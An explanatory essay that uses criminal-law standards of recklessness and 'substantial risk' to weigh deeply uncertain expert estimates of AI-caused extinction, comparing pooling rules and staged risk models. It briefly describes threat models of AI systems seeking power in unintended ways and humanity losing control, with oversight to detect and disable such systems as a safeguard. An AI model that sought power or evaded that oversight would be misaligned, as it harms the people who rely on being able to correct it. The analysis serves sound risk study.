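# Judging whether a risk is substantial when its probability is deeply uncertain

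## What makes a risk substantial, and why AI extinction is a hard case

A person is reckless if they know that an act is dangerous and do it anyway, without a good enough reason. A driver who races past a school at closing time is reckless even if he hopes to hit nobody. The usual legal definition also requires the risk to be *substantial*. People roughly agree on how large most everyday risks are, but they disagree widely about the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect that AI systems more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, while others regard the idea as close to fantasy. If one expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 90%, it is hard to say whether the risk is substantial.

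Whether a risk is substantial depends partly on what "substantial" means, and judges and legal scholars have already done a good deal of work on that. It also depends on which probability to use. The law helps less here, because courts seldom have to choose between two figures that differ by a factor of 900.

### Size and justification

The standard definition of recklessness comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes issued in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will have a certain result, or that a circumstance that makes the conduct criminal exists. The nature and degree of the risk must also make disregarding it a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation,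 given the purpose of his conduct and the circumstances known to him. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many American states copied from it when they rewrote their criminal law. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), US Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan called the Code's wording "the most common formulation" of recklessness.

Whether a risk is substantial depends on how big it is, while whether it is unjustifiable depends on what the person was trying to achieve by taking it. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk is substantial, but the surgeon is not reckless, because the operation is the patient's only chance. Similarly, someone who argues that AI is worth developing because it will cure diseases is offering a justification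 for the risk, which does not show that the risk is small. The 0.1% expert and the 90% expert disagree about the size of the risk, so their disagreement bears first on whether it is substantial.

The drafters deliberately attached no number to the word "substantial". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the definition, quotes the Code's Reporter (its chief drafter) from 1955. After listing the factors to weigh, he conceded that any statement of the final value judgment would "beg the question in the last analysis", and he left it to the jury to decide whether the conduct deserved condemnation. The Hawaiian commentators add that nobody can define precisely which risks the criminal law forbids a person to ignore. To learn how large a substantial risk is, one must therefore look at how courts have decided actual cases.

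### The skier at Vail

Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, worked as a lift operator on Vail mountain in Colorado. On April 20, 1997, the last day of the season, he finished his shift and skied down towards the base. An expert skier whom Hall passed estimated that Hall was going about three times as fast as he was. He described Hall leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance, bouncing straight down the slope from bump to bump. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He struck Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and fractured the thickest part of Cobb's skull, killing him.

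Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but two courts in turn dismissed the charge before trial. The district court reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". Skiing too fast kills someone far less than half the time, so under that test Hall could not have been reckless no matter how badly he skied.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the test, holding that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below fifty percent, because the size of a risk depends on both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm. The judges gave the example of a person who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is no more than one in six, but nobody would call the risk insubstantial. By the same reasoning, a fairly high probability of a very minor harm is probably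 not a substantial risk. The judges quoted with approval a Utah court's remark that "only some likelihood" of death might be enough for most people.

The judges then applied this to a probability much lower than one in six. A detective had testified that in eleven years he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on Vail mountain, and the judges conceded that the risk of Hall's killing someone "was probably slight". They still held that a reasonable person could find it substantial, and sent the case back for trial.

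*Hall* is a limited precedent because the court decided only whether there was enough evidence to hold a trial, and at that stage it had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. The judges decided that Hall's risk could be substantial and left it to a jury to say whether it was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, the jury found Hall guilty of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence. He received 90 days in jail, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. In Colorado, negligence requires the same risk as recklessness but not awareness of it. A jury that followed the law must therefore have thought the risk substantial and unjustifiable, even though it was slight.

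The judges in *Hall* established that the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to make a risk substantial. Extinction is about as large as a harm can be, so the probability that counts as substantial should be lower for extinction than for one death on a ski slope. The judges gave no rule for calculating how much lower.

### How small a risk can count

Australian federal law has a definition derived from the American one, under which a person is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and it is unjustifiable, in the circumstances known to him, to take it. The Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, part of an official guide for practitioners, calls the standard of substantial risk "obviously vague". It suggests that legislators chose the phrase for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning", since the same words have to apply to both murder and the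 most trivial federal offences. It considers it comparatively clear that the harm need not be more likely than not, which the Colorado judges also concluded. Courts in the state of Victoria had for a time required that the harm be more likely than not, but they dropped that requirement in 1993 in a case about Russian roulette.

The guide reports a position from the textbook *Howard's Criminal Law* on how far below one half a substantial risk can be. In that textbook, the test varies with how socially acceptable the conduct is. If the conduct has no redeeming social value, anything more than a "bare logical possibility" of harm counts as a substantial risk. According to the guide, other textbook writers are more cautious, though most appear to accept that a merely "possible" harm is enough for offences other than murder.

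If that is right, then for a pointless stunt that might end the human race, a 0.1% chance would be more than enough to count as substantial. But even people who want to stop AI development usually grant that it has some value, so the most permissive version of the textbook's rule does not automatically apply to it. The rule is also awkward because it makes the size of the risk depend partly on how worthwhile the conduct is, which "unjustifiable" was supposed to cover.

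The American text has the same ambiguity, as Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay that first appeared in 2003, points out. On one reading "substantial" is a fixed threshold. The person must be aware of, say, a 5% risk, and it makes no difference whether the harm is a death, a bruise or the sale of liquor to a minor. On the other reading the threshold moves. It might move with the harm, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial while a risk of mere injury has to reach 10%. It might also move with the lack of justification, so that a man who fires a gun into the air to frighten someone is reckless about killing even though he thinks the chance of it tiny. (The percentages are Simons's illustrations; no court has adopted them.)

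The drafters' commentary supports both readings. They repeatedly mentioned awareness that a risk is substantial, but never awareness that it is unjustifiable, which suggests two separate requirements. Yet they wrote in one footnote that "less substantial risks might suffice" where a person cannot even claim a justification. Simons thinks it is unclear which reading they meant to endorse. He suggests one possible remedy, which is to delete "substantial" and ask only whether the person consciously took an unjustifiable risk.

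That would suit a jury, which has to reach a single verdict on the whole of someone's conduct. But people who disagree about the benefits of AI may still agree about how dangerous it is, and they can only find this out if they discuss the danger separately. The approach in *Hall* allows for that. It treats a risk as substantial if it is large enough, given the harm it threatens, that taking it calls for justification. The threshold is the probability above which a risk of a given harm counts as substantial, so it varies with the harm, and the reasons for taking the risk are considered afterwards. Calling the risk of extinction substantial in this sense means that whoever runs it has to justify doing so, but leaves open whether they are reckless.

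### Frequencies, credences and deep uncertainty

Using a threshold requires a probability to compare with it, and "probability" has two common meanings. One is frequency, which is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. The other is credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

The difference often does not matter. Someone who buys one ticket in a raffle of 200 has one chance in 200 of winning. A single ticket would win that often if the organisers ran the draw over and over, and a sensible buyer should be that confident of winning. Anybody who counts the tickets gets the same answer. These are known odds, and so are the odds with the revolver in *Hall*, since anyone can count the chambers.

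Now suppose a man asks his sister for a loan to open a kind of shop that nobody in town has tried before. To estimate the chance that she loses her money, she could look up how often new shops fail, how often first-time owners fail, or how often loans within families go unpaid. These rates differ, and it is not obvious that any of them fits her brother. She and her husband may disagree about which comparison is apt, and collecting more figures won't settle the disagreement. She is facing deep uncertainty, the condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. She can still have a credence, and if she lends the money she is acting on something like one, but she can't take it directly from any of these rates.

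The Vail case already had this problem to some extent. The figure of two deaths in eleven years covers everyone who skied there, most of whom were in control. Nobody had counted how often a man skiing as Hall did kills somebody. The Colorado Supreme Court warned against using the broad category in such cases. Driving a truck carries little risk of death, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway carries a good deal, so a court has to look at the particular conduct. That is plainly right, but the more closely the description fits the particular act, the fewer similar cases there are to count, and the more the jurors must rely on judgment.

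Courts, however, usually describe the probability of harm as "objective", and Johnson, in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011), explains why criminal law theorists find that puzzling. If "objective" means calculated from all the facts at the moment of the act, the probability is always 1 or 0. Given the exact position and speed of both men, Cobb was going to die. A probability between 0 and 1 exists only relative to limited information, and the theorists object that there is no principled way to decide how much a hypothetical "reasonable person" knows about, for example, the dangers of keeping a particular breed of dog. Johnson would calculate the probability from what the person who acted knew about the circumstances, leaving out his mistaken beliefs. Whose information should count when that person is an AI developer is a separate problem. Johnson and his opponents agree on the point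 that matters here, that the probability in a recklessness case depends on what someone knows.

This answers the objection that it is meaningless to talk about the probability of human extinction because extinction has never happened, could happen only once and so has no frequency. By that standard, much of the law of recklessness would be meaningless too. A harder objection is that specialists in AI lack the kind of shared background knowledge that jurors rely on. Jurors have no statistics about a skier like Hall, but they know what speed does, what bodies are like and how hard it is to turn on bumps, and people who share this background tend to end up with similar credences. Specialists in AI have no such shared background about systems more capable than people. They disagree about whether those systems would pursue aims of their own and whether anyone could correct them in time. These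 are disagreements about the model, like the one that left the sister and her husband with different answers.

People in the field call the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe P(doom). Published estimates range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The people who give these estimates do not always have the same outcome or period in mind.

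### Five invented experts

This makes real estimates awkward to reason with, so this section uses an invented panel of five experts. Each gives a credence for the same event, human extinction caused by AI, over the same period. Their credences are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. These figures don't come from a survey, so they are not evidence about what share of actual experts put the risk at 20% or above. The spread is deliberately wide so that different ways of handling it give clearly different results. With a fixed threshold of 5%, for instance, two experts are below the threshold, two are above it and one is exactly on it.

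Somebody who has heard all five estimates could respond in several ways. They could combine the figures into a single probability, by averaging or by some other rule, and compare that with the threshold. They could also set the panel aside and use the credence of the developer who is running the risk, since recklessness concerns what a person consciously disregards. Some philosophers would keep the whole range from 0.1% to 90%, but they would then need a rule for the case where the threshold falls inside it. Others would lean towards the worse end because it is reasonable to be wary of unknown odds. A precautionary principle, which calls for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability, would make the exact figure less important. The disagreement itself could also be the reason for concern, since the fact that informed people cannot rule out a catastrophe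 may be enough to require a justification from whoever risks it. Finally, one could reject all five numbers as guesses too unreliable to use, but would then have to decide whether a risk with no usable probability can be substantial.

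## Combining the expert estimates into one probability

The simplest response to five different estimates is to combine them into one figure, which statisticians call pooling, and compare that figure with the threshold. The main reason for doing this is that somebody has to decide. A developer either trains the next system or doesn't, and waiting for better evidence is also a choice with drawbacks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should weigh warnings of disaster, compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who feared for the space shuttle Challenger before it broke up in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have only imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. The paper concludes that when they cannot avoid a choice, "there is no alternative to working with these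 rough materials".

Any choice also implies odds, whether or not the person has thought about them. A homeowner who turns down flood insurance at 300 dollars a year on a house worth 300,000 dollars is acting as though the yearly chance of losing the house is below about one in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that a system brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it kills everyone. If *p* is the probability of extinction, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

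$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Someone who goes ahead despite thinking the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit is betting that the probability of the loss is below 1%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) similarly writes that our actions often express "bets" about the distant future, even when we have made no explicit forecast.

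A single choice only shows that someone's probability is above or below some level. But a person whose choices imply different odds on the same event can lose money for certain. A man might be willing to pay 20 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow, and also be willing to sell that ticket for 10. A dealer could then repeatedly buy the ticket from him for 10 dollars and sell it back for 20, making 10 dollars each time whether or not it rains. Using one probability for all his choices protects him from this.

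The remaining worry is that nobody knows what the right probability is. For a single bet, however, uncertainty about a probability just averages out to another probability. Suppose a bag of 100 balls contains either 10 black ones or 30, and someone tossed a fair coin to decide which. The chance of drawing a black ball is 20%, exactly as it would be from a bag known to contain 20. In general, if one of several models *M* is correct, the probability of extinction *D* is

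$$P(D) = \sum_i P(M_i)\,P(D \mid M_i)$$

where the first factor is one's confidence in a model and the second is the probability of extinction if that model is right. Somebody who thinks each of the five invented experts equally likely to have the right model can put in one fifth for each first factor, and the experts' own credences for the second.

### The mean and the geometric mean of odds

That calculation is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean:

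$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

For credences of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, it gives 23.2%. The median, which is the estimate of the middle expert, is 5%.

The main rival to the arithmetic mean works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 90% is odds of 9. To pool by this rule, one converts each estimate into odds, multiplies them together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

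$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

The panel's odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The fifth root of their product is 0.065, which corresponds to a probability of 6.1%. Two reasonable rules therefore give 23.2% and 6.1% for the same five estimates, and a threshold of 10% would fall between them.

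Changing a single expert shows why the rules differ:

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 23.2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% becomes exactly zero | 23.2% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% becomes all but one in a billion | 25.2% | 5% | 73% |

The arithmetic mean depends on differences in percentage points, so it barely changes when an expert moves from one in a thousand to one in a billion, a difference of less than a tenth of a point. The 90% expert alone accounts for 18 of the mean's 23.2 points. (Whether a small weight on pessimists is enough by itself to make a risk substantial is a separate question.) The geometric mean depends on ratios, so the same move changes it a great deal. It is equally sensitive to changes near 100%, as the last row shows. An expert who is certain can therefore determine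 the result alone, and if one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the geometric mean is undefined.

The best argument for the arithmetic mean is the bag argument. If one of the experts has the right model and you can't tell which, the mean is the probability of extinction given what you know. The mean also adds up properly. If one expert gives a 1% chance of extinction through an accident with AI and a separate 1% chance through deliberate misuse, while another gives 40% and 10%, the means for the two routes are 20.5% and 5.5%. These add up to 26%, which is also the mean of the experts' totals. With the geometric rule, the answer depends on whether one adds before or after pooling. Pooling each route first gives 7.6% and 3.2%, or 10.8% together, but pooling the experts' totals gives 12.5%.

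The geometric rule has a similar advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose everyone on the panel learns something that doubles the odds of extinction. The geometric rule gives 11.6% whether the experts revise their estimates before pooling or someone revises the pooled estimate afterwards. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The experts' revised estimates average 28%, but doubling the odds of the original 23.2% average gives 37.7%. A defender of the mean can reply that the weights should change too. An expert who thought extinction more likely than the others did also thought this evidence more likely, so that expert's model has gained some credibility. Once the weights reflect this, both calculations give 37.7%. But then equal weights can only be a starting point, and someone has to track how well each expert's model predicts the evidence.

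### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about the risks of AI. Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The Fund's own central figure was 15%.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked them for the probability of each step in a chain of events that would end in catastrophe. He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat the process 5,000 times. He took this method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. More than half of the simulated results were below 3%, but around 5% were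 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulated results. To keep the odds finite, Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more confident than one who wrote 100%.

The results cluster near zero because each is a product of probabilities, and a single low probability makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%. A high probability at another step cannot offset the low one, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

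On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bates posted the essay, several readers liked looking at the whole spread of results but criticized the headline figure of 1.6%. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same simulations was 9.65%.

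Another objection used a gamble whose chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, each equally likely. A win pays 80 dollars and a loss costs 20. The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, which makes the gamble worth 5 dollars on average. The geometric rule gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who trusted that figure would expect to lose 11 dollars and refuse. But a person who accepted thousands of such gambles would make about 5 dollars on each.

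Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that any average hid what mattered. He compared the problem to owning a house in a neighbourhood where a careless electrician once worked. The chance of a fire is 50% a year if the electrician wired the house and 1% if he didn't. Bates argued that insuring the house as though the chance were somewhere in between is wrong either way, and that the owner should find out who did the wiring. That is good advice, but an owner who can't find out needs the average to decide how much insurance to buy.

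The reader who proposed the gamble accepted the geometric mean for pooling different people's forecasts, and insisted on the arithmetic mean only for one's own remaining uncertainty. That seems a sensible compromise, though the five invented experts could fall under either heading. If they are all reading the same evidence and each misjudges it by some multiple, taking the geometric mean of their odds should roughly cancel the errors, and 6.1% is the better summary. If they hold different models and at most one of them is right, the panel is like the bag of balls, and the arithmetic mean of 23.2% is the answer. AI specialists disagree largely about models, which favours the arithmetic mean.

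### Multiplying the stages of a catastrophe

The steps in Bates's survey came from Carlsmith, who split the question into stages and multiplied their probabilities to get a single number, without pooling anyone's estimates. Existing analyses of AI catastrophe mostly express uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues for explicit models with an example from California, where oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. A model turned their attention to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan.

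Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would allow them to do. He gives this 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
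4. Some systems in use will seek power in such ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them. The first four come to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or 13.5%, and the last two bring the total down to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%. His definition of catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control in which people survive, so neither figure is strictly an estimate of extinction.

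Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and lists several ways the method can mislead. People may find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. The total also depends on how many premises the argument is split into. Someone who gives 80% to anything that sounds plausible will end up at 26% after six premises and 11% after ten. Compressing the argument into fewer premises can make the total too high, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith regards his total as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if people built such systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives.

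The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways in which humanity might survive. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. *Alignment* means that powerful AI arrives but its goals keep it from destroying us, and *oversight* means that people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

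$$P(D) = P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C \mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C)\times P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

Here *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* stand for the success of the four safeguards, ¬ means "not", and each factor is the probability that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work out the results for several imaginary people:

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
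|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist thinks each safeguard a ninth as likely to work as the strong optimist does, and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times as high. Ranges widen in the same way. If each safeguard has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the probability of destruction lies between about 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.)

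Despite this spread, Cappelen and colleagues think the method supports a figure of at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the probability of destruction below 5% then requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. They consider that too much confidence, given the problems they find with both. The argument depends on accepting the 80% limit. A reader who is 95% sure of a plateau can stay at 5% or less even if alignment and oversight are certain to fail. The figure covers a period of a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

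### Grossi's criticism

The 6.25% in the middle of this range looks like a natural starting point for somebody who has no idea whether any of the safeguards will work. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, shows that it isn't. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which is only possible if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the ways in which oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, that half is gone, the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of destruction rises to

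$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.4\%$$

If more of the methods depend on a successful ban, so that only a third remain after the earlier failures, the result is 10.4%.

This does not affect the formula itself, as Grossi acknowledges. Its last factor is already the probability that oversight fails after everything else has failed, so someone who thought carefully about that situation and still said 50% would be entitled to 6.25%. But Grossi undermines the idea that a person without information should say 50%, because the answer depends on how finely that person divides up the possibilities.

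The probability of destruction can also fall. There may be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, which a fifth, catch-all safeguard can represent. Giving it a 50% chance of working halves the probability of destruction to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate ways of surviving, each with an even chance, the probability drops to 0.39%. So someone who claims complete ignorance throughout can arrive at anything from 0.39% to 10.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, so the most anyone can offer is a probability of destruction conditional on the catch-all.

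His last objection is that the safeguards interact. An attempt to ban AI research might cut off funding for work on understanding AI, and if a powerful system emerged anyway, people would be less able to oversee it. He suggests something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents led countries to cut back research and left them running older, less safe reactors. Someone using the formula could account for this by lowering the estimated chance that oversight works after a failed ban. But she would have to notice the interaction first, and she couldn't treat the safeguards as separate projects when deciding what to do.

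In their published replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer a related objection from the philosopher Leonard Dung, though they do not respond to Grossi. Dung argues that because their list of survival stories may be incomplete, their method gives only an upper bound on the risk. They agree in principle and accept a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. If you list the reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you could in theory forget one, but it would be odd if he then stayed away for a reason not on the list.

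The party analogy is weaker than it looks because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Grossi's examples are closer to the case of AI. Engineers first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound on the probability of disaster because he listed the steps to disaster and may have missed other routes to it. Cappelen and colleagues listed the ways out and may have missed some, so their estimate is an upper bound. Nobody can measure how much these omissions bias either estimate.

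### Whose opinions count, and how often

Staged estimates still need inputs, and anyone who gets them from several people has to pool them, which requires weights. Even equal weights make the result depend on who is on the panel. If two more sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% join, the arithmetic mean falls from 23.2% to 16.6%, the geometric mean of odds from 6.1% to 1.9%, and the median from 5% to 1%. Selection affects real panels too. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it. Someone who has no interest in the subject, or thinks it silly, is unlikely to spend years becoming an expert on it. Weighting experts by their past accuracy would be better, but nobody knows how accurate they are.

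Experts also influence one another. Suppose the 20% expert has two colleagues who took their figure from the same report he used. Counting all three as separate opinions raises the median from 5% to 20% and the geometric figure to 8.8%, although nobody has learned anything new. The arithmetic mean falls slightly, to 22.3%, because 20% is below it. Bates encountered this problem when he searched for models of AI risk to use in his analysis. He found eleven, but ten were reviews of Carlsmith's report that put new numbers into Carlsmith's stages.

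Averaging also goes wrong when experts have separate evidence. For example, two doctors might both start from even odds that a patient has a disease, run independent tests, and each conclude that the probability is 80%. Each test multiplies the odds by four, so the two together multiply the odds by 16, which makes the probability 94%. Both pooling rules give 80%. To combine opinions correctly, one has to know how much of the evidence behind them overlaps, and a list of five percentages doesn't include that.

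A pooled figure also doesn't show how much evidence there is in total. Suppose a shipowner knows from long records that 5% of voyages on a route end in a sinking. Another owner has a new ship and thinks there is a 5% chance that its design is so bad that it will sink on any voyage, and otherwise no danger. Both put the risk of the next voyage at 5%. But if the first owner's ship comes home safely, the risk on its next trip is still 5%, while the second owner now knows that his ship is sound. If each owner sends out two ships, and both of the second owner's have the new design, the chance of losing both is 0.25% for the first owner and 5% for the second. The second owner also has a good reason to pay for an inspection before anyone sails, since it could show whether the design is sound, whereas the first has nothing comparable to inspect.

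Someone who defends using a single number can accept all of this. They can keep the full distribution for deciding whether to gather more evidence, and use the average for deciding whether to sail. The crew's danger on the next voyage is the same in both cases. The objection that the cases would diverge over many voyages has less force for extinction than for ships, because extinction can happen only once. But the difference does affect how we should judge the owners. If the second owner could have had the hull inspected cheaply and didn't, he has less excuse for risking the crew than the first, even though the risk was 5% in both cases.

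Pooled estimates pose a separate problem for recklessness, because a reckless person knows about a risk and disregards it. None of the five experts believes that the probability is 23.2%, and a developer who has never met them may not believe it either. A court could hardly convict him of consciously disregarding an average that someone else calculated later.

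## Using the developer's own estimate

A developer who has never heard of the panel's average still has some idea of how dangerous her own work is. Since recklessness is the conscious disregard of a risk, it seems natural to judge her by her own estimate. If she puts the chance of extinction at 10% and builds the system anyway, she is knowingly taking a 10% risk, and a colleague's estimate of 0.1% would not excuse her. But she is not reckless if she honestly believes the chance is one in a million, however strongly the expert who puts it at 90% objects.

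The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend this view in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), which they wrote with Stephen Morse. In a 2010 review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons quotes their example of a man who drops a bowling ball off a building to measure the force of gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman would put it slightly lower, and a window washer with a better view knows that there are very few people down there. Alexander and Ferzan think it would be arbitrary to judge the man by any one onlooker's estimate, and that he is reckless because of the risk he believed he was taking.

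The book chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2009) argues that whether a risk is substantial is not independent of whether it is justified. In its theory, a person's culpability depends on how likely she believes the various harms to be and on her reasons for risking them, with no separate requirement that the risk be substantial. Taking even a tiny risk can therefore be culpable if the reason is bad enough, which amounts to setting the threshold for substantial risk at zero for every harm.

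Simons says an unfriendly critic might find the results absurd. Suppose Franklin walks through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The risk is tiny, but nothing justifies it, so his walk would be a crime. Alexander and Ferzan accept a similar result for Frankie, who drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. They think the drive itself is reckless, since even careful driving is slightly dangerous and hers benefits nobody. Simons agrees, but adds that if she dropped a friend off at a shop on the way, that small benefit would probably justify the drive.

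Simons is not hostile to the theory, and has himself suggested dropping the Code's threshold. But he points out that people often consent to very small risks, or would if asked. A man might give his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. If he has no reason to think it less safe than any other, she might be happy to accept.

A developer who believes there is a 10% risk of extinction gets little help from appealing to consent or to the smallness of the risk. Alexander and Ferzan set no threshold below which a risk needs no justification, and this matters more for a developer who puts the risk at one in a million. They would require her to have a good reason too, which makes sense when the harm is extinction. But they would require the same of somebody taking a walk, so their theory can't be used to separate risks that need justification from risks people may ignore.

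### Three probabilities for one developer

A developer's own credence can differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose she believes the risk is 1%. An impartial reader who knew what she knows, including her company's test records, would say 8%. Other companies have results that she could have asked for but didn't, and given those as well, the same reader would say 20%. One could judge her by her credence (1%), by the credence that all the available evidence supports (20%), or by the objective probability, if there is such a thing.

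The objective probability can't be calculated from all the facts, because it would then always be 0 or 1, as the skiing case showed. Johnson instead calculates it from the facts the person knew, which gives 8% here, whatever the developer concludes from them. He bases this on the Code's phrase "the circumstances known to him", which the drafters took from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He argues that they chose "known" deliberately, because elsewhere in the Code they wrote "as he believes them to be". So a mistaken belief that her engineers have fixed a fault doesn't lower the developer's figure.

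Johnson supports this with the law on police searches, where judges routinely calculate probabilities in the same way. Whether an officer had good enough grounds for a search depends on the facts he knew, not on how sure he felt. For example, the smell of patchouli oil in a car helps to justify a search only if the officer knew that drug traffickers sometimes use the oil to hide the smell of marijuana.

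This is difficult to apply to AI because known facts support a probability only in combination with background knowledge. Holmes relied on "common experience" for that knowledge. In an 1884 case, he upheld the conviction of a doctor named Pierce, who had killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Manufacturers had been producing kerosene for only about thirty years. Johnson points out that the same treatment would have been just as poisonous in 1853, but few people would have known it. The probability that matters in law would therefore have been lower.

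Powerful AI is more like kerosene in 1853 than like skiing, because specialists don't share background knowledge about it the way jurors do about skiing. The five hypothetical experts could all read the developer's test records and still disagree. Johnson's method is useful against a developer who ignores what is in her own files, but it can't by itself narrow a range of 0.1% to 90% down to a single figure.

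However, it separates two questions that Alexander and Ferzan combine. In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson complains that criminal codes don't separate the question of which risks the law prohibits from the question of when a particular person deserves blame for disregarding one. Johnson thinks the Code's definition covers both. The facts known to the developer determine whether the risk is substantial, and her state of mind helps to determine whether she is culpable.

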